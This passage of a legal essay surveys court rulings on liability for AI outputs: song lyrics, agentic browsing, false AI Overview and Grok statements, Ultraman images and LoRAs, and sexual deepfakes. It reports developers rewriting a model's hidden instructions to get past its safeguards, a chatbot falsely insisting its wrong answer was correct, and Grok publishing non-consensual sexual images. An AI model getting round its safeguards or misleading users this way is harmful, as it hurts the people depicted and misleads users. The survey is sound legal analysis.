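A general chatbot seems safe under this test because it has many lawful uses and OpenAI does not advertise it as a source of free newspaper articles. A provider that sold a "lyrics expert" and promised customers the full text of any song would face a much higher risk of liability. *Cox* does not change vicarious liability, a separate rule for those who profit directly from infringement they have the right and ability to control.

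The effect on the AI cases was quick. OpenAI asked Judge Stein to dismiss the claim about users, and the *New York Times* dropped it (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026). In August, Stein refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add new theories of this kind against Microsoft because they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints so late (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026). Microsoft (2026) has since used *Cox* against book authors, arguing that a company is not liable merely because it knows of infringement and does too little to stop it.

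*Cox* makes the volitional conduct rule far more important. Direct infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent, so if OpenAI makes the copy when ChatGPT reproduces an article, it infringes unless it has a defence such as fair use. If the user makes the copy, OpenAI will usually not be liable, and the newspaper must find and sue individual users. The argument that failed in Munich therefore matters more to OpenAI in New York, where winning it would remove most of the company's potential liability for outputs.

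### When an AI agent visits a website

Deciding who acts is even harder when the system clicks buttons and buys things for the user. The Ninth Circuit considered this in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on 4 August 2026. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can, for example, find and order goods on Amazon. Amazon tried to block the assistant and told Perplexity to stop. When that failed, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation.

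The trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store. According to the Harvard JOLT Digest, she drew on an older social media case and reasoned that a customer's consent couldn't replace Amazon's permission. The Ninth Circuit cancelled her order without deciding that issue, because it thought Amazon would probably fail to prove that Perplexity had accessed anything.

The judges began by asking whether Perplexity itself communicates directly with Amazon's servers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out their account of how the system works:

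1. The browser runs on the user's own computer, and only the browser exchanges data with Amazon's servers.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers reply with instructions, and the assistant carries them out on the page.
4. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

Perplexity therefore did not communicate with Amazon directly. The judges then rejected the idea that Perplexity gained access by using the assistant as its tool, because the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. They also found that the assistant itself could not be the one gaining access. The law applies to "whoever" does so, and the judges called the assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, considers treating the user as the one who gains access both legally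 and technically correct.

The Ninth Circuit acknowledged, in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), that Perplexity's assistant depends on both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers. The user may say only "buy me a kettle", and Perplexity's system then decides where to click. If control over the details had mattered, as it did in Munich, Perplexity could plausibly have been treated as the one performing the act. The Ninth Circuit looked instead at whose computer made the connection. This test suits a law about breaking into computers, but the answer could change if Perplexity ran the same browser on its own servers, even if the user's request and the result were the same. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit.

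The result under California's similar law is more debatable, because that law also covers a person who *causes* access. Perplexity's instructions arguably caused each step on the page, but the judges held that the two claims had to succeed or fail together.

The judges also feared that a ruling for Amazon might make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access, and courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. But treating the user as the person who accesses the site also creates a risk for users, as Goldman points out in the comments on McCarthy. Amazon had made clear that it objected to these agents, and the judges noted that it remains free to regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

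The decision covers only the meaning of "access" on these facts. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including tort law, for the assistant's actions. If the assistant ordered forty kettles instead of one, the ruling would not determine whether Perplexity or its user had to pay.

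## Google's AI Overviews in Munich: when an answer counts as the provider's own statement

If someone looks up a company on Google to learn about it and the AI Overview falsely calls the company a fraud, the user has not made that accusation. On 28 May 2026, six months after ruling against OpenAI over song lyrics, the Munich Regional Court held Google directly responsible for such an answer. It granted two publishers an interim injunction, a fast court order based on limited evidence.

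The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's generative AI writes above the ordinary search results.

### A mix-up between companies

LG München I (2026) describes two related Munich companies. One runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, which sells the publications of twelve publishing brands. The other, GeraMond, publishes books and magazines, mainly about technology and history. On 20 January 2026, an AI Overview about Verlagshaus24 opened with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices and that people often saw it as a scam. It then listed supposed features of the scam, such as tricking customers into subscriptions and changing names to avoid being traced, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to find a lawyer. Six days later, another search produced different wording and a new accusation, that the shop sent unexpected bills for "Premium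 Gold" packages after telephone calls.

The claim about telephone calls came from a law firm's article about another business. Google's overview linked to this article as its leading source, but the article mentioned neither publisher. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies the overview named, one of which had a similar name. The system had attached real warnings about one business to another.

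The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, a search on 10 February had brought up much the same accusations. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, so Google argued that the court no longer needed to order anything. The judges disagreed, because Google had not promised to pay a penalty if the accusations returned, and its algorithms might well generate them again.

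The query was somewhat leading because it combined the shop's name with *Betrugsmasche*, German for a scam. But Google's autocomplete suggested that word to anyone who typed the name, so a customer with no suspicions could have reached the accusation by accepting the suggestion.

### Why the summary was Google's own statement

German law distinguishes between someone who directly causes an unlawful interference with another's rights and someone who only contributes to it. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a search engine that lists links is a contributor, liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. A company counts as a direct cause if the content is its own statement. This includes other people's content that the company has adopted, meaning that a sensible average user would think the company had visibly taken responsibility for it. Courts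 are supposed to be cautious about finding that a company has adopted content.

The Munich judges treated the overviews as Google's own statements for several reasons. The overviews used their own wording and structure, including the opening "Yes", the list of warning signs and the advice. Google had introduced the AI and was the only one able to influence its algorithms. Above all, the overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the search results.

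The last reason, the invented connection between two companies, is the strongest because it gives a court a much narrower basis for holding the provider responsible. If new wording and structure were enough, every summary would become the provider's own statement, however faithfully it reported its sources.

Google pointed out that real customers had complained on review sites about paying for subscriptions they never received and about poor customer service. LG München I held that Google had adopted any such complaints by turning them into statements that no reviewer had written in that form. Google then had to prove that the accusations were true, and anonymous reviews were not enough. Google therefore lost even to the extent that the overviews only repeated customers' accusations. Under the American material contribution test, it would have a much better defence for that part of the answer.

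Because the statements were Google's own, the EU's hosting exemption did not apply. Freedom of expression also protected Google less than it might protect a newspaper columnist. The judges considered some of the accusations to be opinions, which German law protects even when they are harsh. But an algorithm had produced these opinions, and nobody at Google held them. In the judges' view, Google offered the overviews mainly as a business activity, and the opinions rested on a false connection.

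The publishers won only part of their case. For example, the judges refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, because it would not damage a company's reputation enough to require Google to prove it was true.

### Why the autocomplete ruling did not help

Google relied on two earlier decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In the first, from 2013, a businessman complained that Google's autocomplete added "Scientology" and "fraud" to his name. The Federal Court held that Google was in principle responsible for these suggestions, since its own program had formed the combinations. But it criticised Google only for failing to prevent the harm, and Google could not be expected to prevent it until it knew about the problem. In 2018 the Federal Court was similarly lenient about ordinary search results, because a search engine cannot investigate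 every page it finds and people could hardly use the internet without search engines.

The Munich judges thought an overview went well beyond both. Autocomplete suggests a question, whereas the overview answered one. Google could also check an overview against its source pages without contacting anybody. People can navigate the internet without overviews because the ordinary links are still there. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but offered no evidence.

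The 2013 ruling is harder to set aside than this suggests, because the Federal Court treated the suggestions as Google's own and still required notice. So Google is not necessarily liable for an overview from the moment it appears just because the overview is its own statement. The judges at LG München I wrote that a court might consider requiring notice before a provider has to check an answer, but the publishers had given notice twice, by email and through the form.

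The judges refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations. Google had argued that it couldn't tell from the complaint whether the publishers had ties to the other companies. The judges replied that such a limit would leave a gap in the law. The publishers could not sue the websites behind the overview, because those websites had never accused them of anything. If Google could also ignore every complaint that needed investigation, the publishers would have nobody to sue. This reasoning is persuasive for the invented connection but weaker for the customers' complaints, since somebody did write those.

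### Readers who could have checked

Google also argued that sensible users could follow the links and compare them with the overview, and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered with a rule from press law. A newspaper is responsible for a front-page headline that makes a complete claim, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. An overview can likewise be understood without its sources, and these contained no indication that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to open all the links.

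Google offers the summary to save people from reading the sources, so it can hardly rely on them to check it. Users who do check may still be unable to tell whether the summary is correct. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Oumi, which found that 91 percent of the overviews it tested were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56 percent of those correct answers.

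A more prominent warning might change how readers understand an overview. Becker and Hill (2026), in *German Court holds search engine operator liable for "AI Overview"*, expect search companies to add caveats and perhaps to ask users to accept that some results will mislead them. However, users' consent would not bind the publishers.

### Google's reply, and a different view in Berlin

Google told The Decoder that its overviews are "designed to reflect the information that exists on the web" and that the overwhelming majority are accurate. It repeated that people can verify the answers. According to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, which relays a Reuters report, Google said the case was about narrow, specific errors and planned to appeal. The accuracy of other overviews is relevant to whether Google was careful, but not to whether this one was false.

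*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, raises a broader objection. Search engines have always used automated processes to rank and present information, so the firm doubts that putting it into natural language should automatically make the provider responsible for it. An output depends on the model, the prompt and outside sources, and wide liability could lead providers to block too much. Grünecker prefers that providers manage risks and investigate complaints. The objection is strong against the judges' reliance on new wording, but much weaker against their reliance on the invented connection, which neither the user nor any website had supplied.

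Grünecker finds support in a Berlin judgment from four days later. A perfume company wanted Google to stop mentioning its brands when users asked for "fragrance twins", cheap imitations of well-known perfumes. LG Berlin II (2026) refused, holding that an average user understands an overview as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create content of its own. It also held that Google does not steer what an overview contains, because that depends on what others have published.

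The Munich and Berlin results are compatible. The Berlin case depended largely on whether Google had used the trademarks in its own commercial communication, which is a requirement of trademark law. The websites behind the Berlin overviews had also actually compared the perfumes, whereas no website had linked the Munich publishers to the other companies. The courts disagree about how people read an overview, and a higher court may have to settle the question. Their disagreement about control is less serious, because the Munich judges meant control over the algorithms and the Berlin judges meant control over a particular answer.

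### A public chatbot account and a company's own chatbot

A Hamburg court had already treated a chatbot's false claim as its operator's own. On 6 August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, a political campaign group, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly.

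LG Hamburg (2025) banned the claim on 23 September. The judges saw no reason to think readers would discount a statement because an AI had written it. They thought the opposite more likely, since Grok described its own answers as based on facts. xAI was responsible for the statement because it ran the @grok account and had made the statement its own by presenting it there.

The judges issued the brief order without a hearing. xAI had a chance to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true, so nobody tested the reasoning very hard. The public setting also matters. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that Campact learned of the claim because anyone on X could see the exchange. A private answer would not appear on a company's public account, so a court would need another reason to attribute it to the provider, such as the wording and invented content in the Munich case.

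On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm held that a clinic is responsible for what its website's chatbot tells people. According to Vetrugno, the court relied on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Unlike Google, a clinic may not have built the model, but it chose to put the chatbot on its website and knows its doctors and treatments far better than Google knows every publisher in Munich. Attributing the chatbot's answers to the clinic therefore seems easier to justify than attributing AI Overviews to Google.

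The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is similar. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's website chatbot told him that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, when in fact they had to ask before they travelled. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

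The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct rule, so Air Canada argued, much as Google later did, that the reader could have checked. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have trusted one part of the airline's website more than another. Unlike the German courts, it also had to consider fault, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

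Vetrugno sees the Munich, Hamburg and Hamm rulings as converging, along with a Frankfurt decision of September 2025 that accepted such liability in principle under competition law. These rulings agree that a company can't escape responsibility just by blaming the AI. But the Berlin judgment suggests that German courts have not yet agreed on when a summary becomes the company's own statement.

### Whose statement it is, and who was at fault

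The Munich publishers did not have to show that Google had been careless, because German law lets people stop an unlawful interference with their rights whether or not anyone was at fault. To get compensation for lost sales, they would generally also have to prove intention or negligence. American defamation claims are usually for compensation, so even if a court treats an answer as the company's own statement, the company can still win if the plaintiff fails to prove fault.

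OpenAI won such a case in Georgia on 19 May 2025. Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun website, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT replied that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He sued OpenAI, which did not argue in its defence that Riehl or anybody else had written the accusation.

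The judge held that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes and had told Riehl that it could not open the link to the lawsuit. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters also failed to prove fault or show any harm. He argued that OpenAI knew its system could invent things and marketed it for research anyway, but he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false.

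The warnings therefore helped OpenAI's defence much more than users' ability to check the answer helped Google's, partly because the readers differed. Riehl had good reasons to doubt the answer and did doubt it, while the German judges had in mind an average person glancing at the top of a search page. The same warnings might not have helped OpenAI if a customer had believed the answer and cancelled a contract with Walters.

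In July 2026, a Delaware judge declined to extend the Georgia ruling to a case against Google. Robert Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, complained of 22 answers from Google's AI tools, which included invented rape accusations and an invented criminal record. For the purposes of its early motion, Google accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, allowed the claim to continue because the Georgia court had ruled only after seeing the evidence, whereas Google's warnings were not yet in evidence. Unlike Walters, Starbuck could also allege that he had written to Google's legal department twice before any of the 22 answers appeared.

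That could help Starbuck prove fault. He is a public figure, so he must show that Google was more than careless, and a letter identifying the same false claims would be good evidence of that. In Munich, a complaint disposed of the argument that Google had no duty to check before notice, while in Delaware one may show what Google knew.

Some of Starbuck's other evidence looks much weaker. One of Google's tools allegedly generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. A chatbot's answer is poor evidence of how many people received its earlier answers, especially when the lawsuit alleges that the chatbot makes things up. Adams accepted the figure only because a Delaware claim survives at this stage if success is possible, even if it isn't likely.

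Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a stronger claim than Walters had, because it says readers believed what they saw. Former customers reported cancelling contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the government had never sued the company. Wolf River sued in state court in March 2025, and Google then had the case moved to federal court, according to Landymore's *Pants on Fire*. If a court treats Wolf River as a private party, the company will probably need to prove only negligence, but a false answer alone does not establish negligence.

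### When the query contains the accusation

The Munich judges partly resolved how to treat a query that already mentions the wrongdoing. They said the case was about the answer, not the search terms or the suggested word "scam". This seems right, because someone who searches for a shop's name and "scam" may only want reassurance before placing an order, whereas the overview's "Yes" presented the suspicion as fact.

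The case is different when a user asks an AI to repeat an accusation, for example by writing, "My neighbour stole my bike. Turn this into a letter to our landlord." The user knows where the accusation came from, and the landlord will see a letter from the user, so no sensible reader would think the provider was vouching for it. The provider would still have to address the Munich judges' view that Google adopted customers' complaints by rewording them. But Google presented those complaints as an answer to people who hadn't written them, while here the provider returns the user's own claim to the user.

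The answer could change again if the system replies in public. If a user on X asked Grok to confirm that Campact lives on taxpayers' money, and @grok posted that it does, other readers would see a statement on xAI's account, even though the user had supplied the whole accusation. Under the Hamburg reasoning, xAI would probably be responsible for that post, and the user might be responsible for the original one. The German test depends heavily on how readers see the statement, whereas the American material contribution test depends on who supplied the falsehood.

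Leading queries also affect fault and proof of harm. A user who presses a chatbot for accusations has more reason to doubt the result, and Google has argued that Starbuck obtained some of his evidence through manipulative prompts. An American defamation claim fails if the only person who reads the accusation is the person accused. Because the Munich publishers needed an order against future searches, they only had to show what Google displayed when someone typed the shop's name and accepted the suggested word, and did not have to produce a customer who had read the overviews.

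## The Ultraman cases in China: images and models that users upload

In the German cases, the song lyrics and the false accusation came from the provider's own system, and the user had supplied little more than a title or a name. Users can also supply the protected material themselves. Two Chinese lawsuits over Ultraman, a superhero from Japanese television, cover both situations. The Shanghai company that holds the Chinese licence for the character brought both suits. A court in Guangzhou held a provider directly liable because its service drew Ultraman for anyone who typed the name. Courts in Hangzhou held a platform liable only for assisting its users, who had uploaded pictures of Ultraman and trained small add-on models to draw the character.

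### A prompt that contains only a name

The Guangzhou defendant ran a website, called Tab in the published judgment, where a chatbot drew pictures for paying members. King & Wood Mallesons' *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* reports that the prompt "Ultraman" produced a picture identical to one of the originals. A request for Ultraman with long hair then produced a long-haired version.

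On 8 February 2024, about a month after the licence holder sued, the judges ruled that the provider had infringed the right of reproduction through close copies of the character, and the right of adaptation through pictures that mixed the character's features with new ones. According to its translators, the ruling is possibly the first anywhere to hold the operator of a generative AI service directly liable for copyright infringement (Guangzhou Internet Court, 2024).

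The provider blamed an outside supplier, because it had not built the image model and had only connected its website to the supplier's. The judges replied that China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, the Interim Measures, also treats a company that offers AI through such a connection as a provider. But they refused to order the company to delete Ultraman from the training data, because it had not trained the model. This division is sensible, since the company could screen what its customers received but couldn't change its supplier's training data.

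The judges presumed that the provider had access to Ultraman, because the character is famous and Chinese streaming sites carry the series. Jiang and Wu (2024) argue in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence* that the court shifted the burden of proving causation to the defendant by concentrating on the duty of care. The licence holder therefore avoided problems of evidence that claimants face in Europe and America.

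The judges took the provider's fault into account when they considered compensation. They found that it had no complaints system, did not warn users against infringing other people's rights, and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. These failures explain little of the harm. A label might have stopped people from mistaking the picture for an official one, but the picture would still have been an unlawful copy.

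The order to stop was more demanding, requiring the provider to improve its filters until no Ultraman-related prompt produced a substantially similar picture. The provider had blocked the word "Ultraman" once it learned of the lawsuit, but users could still get the character by typing "Tiga", the name of one of the series' heroes, as Wolters Kluwer's *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* recounts. The judges awarded only 10,000 yuan (about €1,270) of the 300,000 claimed, partly because the provider had tried to block the pictures and only paying members could make them.

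### What an add-on model keeps

Someone who wants an image model to draw a particular character well can train a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Training a whole model means adjusting all its weights, which often number in the billions. LoRA training keeps those weights fixed and learns a small set of corrections to add to them.

Suppose one part of the model is a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. A full table of corrections would be just as large. A LoRA instead stores two thin tables, for example one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, and multiplying them gives the full table of corrections. The thin tables contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer, so the file is small enough to share easily.

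On the Hangzhou platform, a user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, picked a base model and adjusted some settings to train the LoRA. Other users could then select the same base model, add the Ultraman LoRA and type a prompt, according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*. Mondaq adds that they could also download the shared models or train them further.

The LoRA does not store the uploaded pictures themselves, but it preserves the character's appearance in a form that strangers can reuse. It can help people who have no pictures of Ultraman and have never trained a model to make thousands of images of him, in poses that nobody uploaded. The user who supplied the protected character and the user who asks for a picture may therefore be different people.

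### The platform as helper

CMS identifies the platform's operator as Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology. Shuimu argued that it offered neutral tools with many lawful uses, that users had chosen and uploaded all the pictures of Ultraman, and that it had met its duties through its user agreement and takedown system. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against it on 25 September 2024 and awarded 30,000 yuan, again a tenth or less of the sum claimed. According to Hogan Lovells, the ruling stood after an appeal that ended in December 2024.

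The judges did not treat Shuimu as the infringer itself. The claim concerned the right to make a work available online, and users had uploaded the material and decided what to publish. Shuimu could be liable for assisting them only if it was at fault. The judges accepted that it did not necessarily have to review training pictures or outputs in advance, but found that it had failed to take reasonable care, for four reasons:

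- **The service and its income.** Shuimu had adapted open-source models for particular uses and offered the results directly to the public. It charged membership fees and rewarded users for publishing models.
- **The obviousness of the infringement.** Ultraman is famous, and pictures of the character appeared on the homepage, in a category called "IP Works" and on the covers of the LoRAs.
- **The likely consequences.** A LoRA draws its character consistently, and any number of users can reuse it.
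- **The available precautions.** Shuimu's user agreement said it would not review uploads. After the lawsuit began, it blocked the material and started checking for infringement, which the judges took as proof that it could have acted earlier.

When a LoRA has Ultraman on its cover, the platform can tell what it will draw before anyone types a prompt. Providers often argue in their defence that they cannot foresee an output because generation is partly random. The judges agreed that this is generally true, but the cover removes most of the uncertainty.

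Shuimu's income is weaker evidence that it was careless, since every commercial platform profits from what its users do. WIPO reports that Hangzhou courts had already imposed a higher duty of care on a marketplace for NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, because it earned money directly from the works and had strong control over them. Shuimu's rewards for publishing models are more relevant than its membership fees, because they encouraged people to share LoRAs, though not infringing ones in particular.

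Using Shuimu's later precautions against it may also discourage companies from fixing problems during a lawsuit. In the Guangzhou case, by contrast, the provider's filter helped reduce the damages even though it was late and incomplete.

The kind of liability seems to have depended on where Ultraman came from. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) attributes the Guangzhou result to the system generating the pictures autonomously. But Shuimu's service also generated pictures whenever someone used the LoRA. If the licence holder had relied on the right of reproduction for those pictures, the judges would have had to decide whether Shuimu or the user made the copies, much as the Munich judges did when they asked who controlled the act.

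### Notice, and infringement that a platform should notice

China's Civil Code has its own rules for online services whose users infringe other people's rights:

- Under Article 1195, a rights holder can send the service a notice with preliminary evidence. The service must forward it to the user and take necessary measures, such as deleting or blocking the material. If it fails to act in time, it shares liability for the additional harm.
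- Article 1196 lets the user reply with evidence that there is no infringement. The service must lift the measures if the rights holder does not then complain to the authorities or sue within a reasonable time.
- Article 1197 makes a service jointly and severally liable with the user if it knew or should have known of the infringement and did not take necessary measures.

The Hangzhou judges found that Shuimu "should have known" about the infringement. This matches Article 1197, which does not require a rights holder to send a notice first. Not requiring a notice is reasonable for pictures on a platform's own homepage. The infringement was so apparent that the EU's hosting exemption might not have protected Shuimu from damages either.

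Notice rules work better for LoRAs than for chatbot answers because the platform has a particular file to remove, even if it can't recall copies people have downloaded.

In a similar case, a Shanghai court ordered a user called Li to pay 50,000 yuan on 3 November 2025 but did not hold the platform liable. HLC's *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* describes how Li took images of Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, used them to train LoRAs and published the results. OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025) attributes the decision on the platform to its compliance with takedown duties.

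Shuimu also claimed to have a takedown system, so such a system cannot fully explain the different results. Ultraman's fame and its prominence on Shuimu's website probably account for the difference.

| Ruling | Source of the character | Liability | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou, February 2024 | An image model from an outside supplier | The provider, directly | 10,000 yuan |
| Hangzhou, September 2024 | Pictures and LoRAs from users | The platform, for assisting users | 30,000 yuan |
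| Shanghai, November 2025 | Images that one user took from the series | The user, but not the platform | 50,000 yuan |

The Shanghai and Guangzhou courts disagree about the right of adaptation. HLC reports that the Shanghai court found that Li infringed the rights of reproduction and online communication but not adaptation, because Li had not put enough creative effort into the LoRA or the pictures. If adaptation requires human creativity, it is hard to see how the Guangzhou provider could have infringed that right when software drew the pictures.

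### False answers and fake reviews

Chinese courts have also looked for fault when a chatbot gives a false answer. In June 2025 a user asked one about university admissions and got the wrong address for a campus. According to Liang, the chatbot generated text insisting that the answer was right, promising to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and inviting the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI“Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that the provider had taken reasonable care by using the industry's common methods for improving accuracy and warning users about mistakes.

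A neighbour accused of a theft that a chatbot made up might have the same difficulty getting compensation, unless the provider had ignored a complaint.

Providers are less able to defend themselves by arguing that they took ordinary care when they design a tool for a doubtful purpose. The Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) reports a ruling against two companies whose AI service wrote recommendation posts for one social media platform. The judges found fault with the tool's operation and its purpose, and awarded the platform 100,000 yuan for unfair competition.

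China's AI regulations focus on providers, as the legal scholars 刘 and 马 point out, so courts judge users largely under general rules such as the Civil Code's rule on fault. In March 2026 a Beijing court applied a demanding standard to someone who had published AI-generated videos falsely claiming that a dead livestreaming host had relied on pills and alcohol to work. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that users must check AI-generated content before publishing it, and that the court ordered an apology and compensation to the host's agency. The owner of the missing bicycle would probably fail this standard by posting a chatbot's claim about an invented witness without checking it.

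### Who produced AlienChat's conversations

In criminal law, it can matter even more whether a company produces harmful content or only helps users produce it. Two developers in Shanghai launched AlienChat, an AI companion app, in June 2023. Police arrested them in April 2024 after a user reported the app. By then, it had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had collected more than 3.6 million yuan in membership fees, according to 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). Examiners sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 of the chats, about 29 percent, as obscene.

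In September 2025 a district court convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. The judges relied heavily on the app's hidden instructions. The developers had connected the app to a language model from abroad and rewritten those instructions to get past the model's ethical limits.

In the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), defence lawyer Zhou Xiaoyang said that the instructions were meant to make the companion more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs. Zhou said that foreign models at the time already tended to give sexual replies, that users had steered the conversations, and that nobody had shared the chats publicly. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that the developers had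 at most helped users to generate the material, and questioned punishing them for helping when nobody had charged the users.

Yan's objection is serious, because helping someone is not normally a crime if what that person does is lawful. The prosecution therefore needed to show that the developers had committed an offence of their own. The rewritten instructions are good evidence of this, but they would be weaker evidence if the unmodified model had been just as likely to write the chats.

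The authorities had disagreed about the offence from the beginning. 刘 (2026) reports in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (The Beijing News) that police detained one of the developers for producing obscene material, but prosecutors eventually charged the offence of disseminating it. The trial court convicted on the basis of production. The appeal court adjourned in January 2026 to consider calling technical experts and held another hearing in May. In its final judgment on 3 December, it convicted both developers of producing and disseminating obscene material and left their sentences unchanged. The first news reports did not give the court's reasons.

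法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes a case in which a court in Yuyao, in eastern China, gave a fuller explanation for treating developers as producers. Six people had broken a model's safeguards and built a paid service that generated sexual chats and pictures. They argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court, whose judgment nobody appealed, answered that users could do so only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output.

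Taken alone, the argument about a framework would make every chatbot provider the producer of whatever its users requested. The Yuyao defendants differ from ordinary providers because they deliberately turned a general model into a tool for making obscene material. Their prison terms ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months. Their service had generated more than 370,000 still pictures but earned only about $24,000. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in charge of the case, said that courts should not let such large picture counts inflate sentences, because AI can produce pictures in bulk at one click. He also said that courts should distinguish private generation on request from public distribution.

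## Offlimits v. xAI: user photographs turned into sexual images

From late December 2025, users of the social network X gave Grok photographs of real people and asked for sexual versions. These users supplied both the material and the harmful aim, so the case for blaming them is stronger than in most of the earlier disputes. On 26 March 2026, an Amsterdam judge still ordered Grok's provider, xAI, to stop the images, but did not decide how much of the harm already done was xAI's fault.

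### From a photograph to a public reply

According to the Amsterdam District Court (2026), Elon Musk announced around 29 December 2025 that people on X could use Grok to edit images posted there. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed for victims in California, describes how this worked. A user tagged Grok's account, @grok, in a post about another person's photograph and wrote what to change. Grok generated the edited picture, and the @grok account posted it publicly, without anyone asking the person in the photograph. X also offered a button for editing any picture in Grok's app or on its website, and another button there shared the result back to X.

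The system therefore preserved a recognisable face, invented what the photograph did not show, and amplified the result by publishing it. The request contained none of the harmful picture. By contrast, a user who tells a chatbot to write that a neighbour stole a bicycle has already supplied the whole accusation and could have typed it without help. A request for a sexual picture of a colleague shows an ugly intention, but most people with that intention couldn't produce a realistic picture themselves.

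The user still chose the victim and usually knew that the victim had not agreed. But a system that refuses to make sexual images of any real person doesn't need to know whether users have uploaded photographs of themselves, which xAI could fairly say its system can't tell. Refusing would disappoint a few people who want such images of themselves, but that seems a small drawback.

### Three million images, and how firm the number is

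The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The researchers sampled 20,000 images from an estimated 4.6 million that Grok had produced and posted to X between 29 December and 8 January. They classified 12,995 (65 percent) as sexualised and thought 101 (about 0.5 percent) probably showed minors in a sexualised way, then applied these proportions to the total (PPC Land, 2026).

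If the sample was random, the first estimate has a sampling error of only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less precise because it depends on 101 pictures, and a reasonable range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range allows for mistakes in the estimated total or in classifying the pictures, and the researchers had to judge age by appearance. "Sexualised" is also broader than "unlawful", since some pictures may have shown people who consented or who do not exist. But the count left out anything that people made in Grok's app or on its website and never posted to X.

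The *New York Times* reached a lower figure. According to Berger Montague's complaint, the newspaper estimated that at least 41 percent of about 4.4 million images posted over nine days, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised imagery of women. It meant the estimate to be conservative and did not count men or children, so the two figures are compatible.

Some later accounts state the estimate more firmly than the researchers did. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The researchers' figure was a central estimate, not a minimum, and they counted pictures that appeared to show sexualised minors, without a legal finding about each one. Even the most cautious of these figures indicates abuse on a very large scale.

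### What Grok could still do in March

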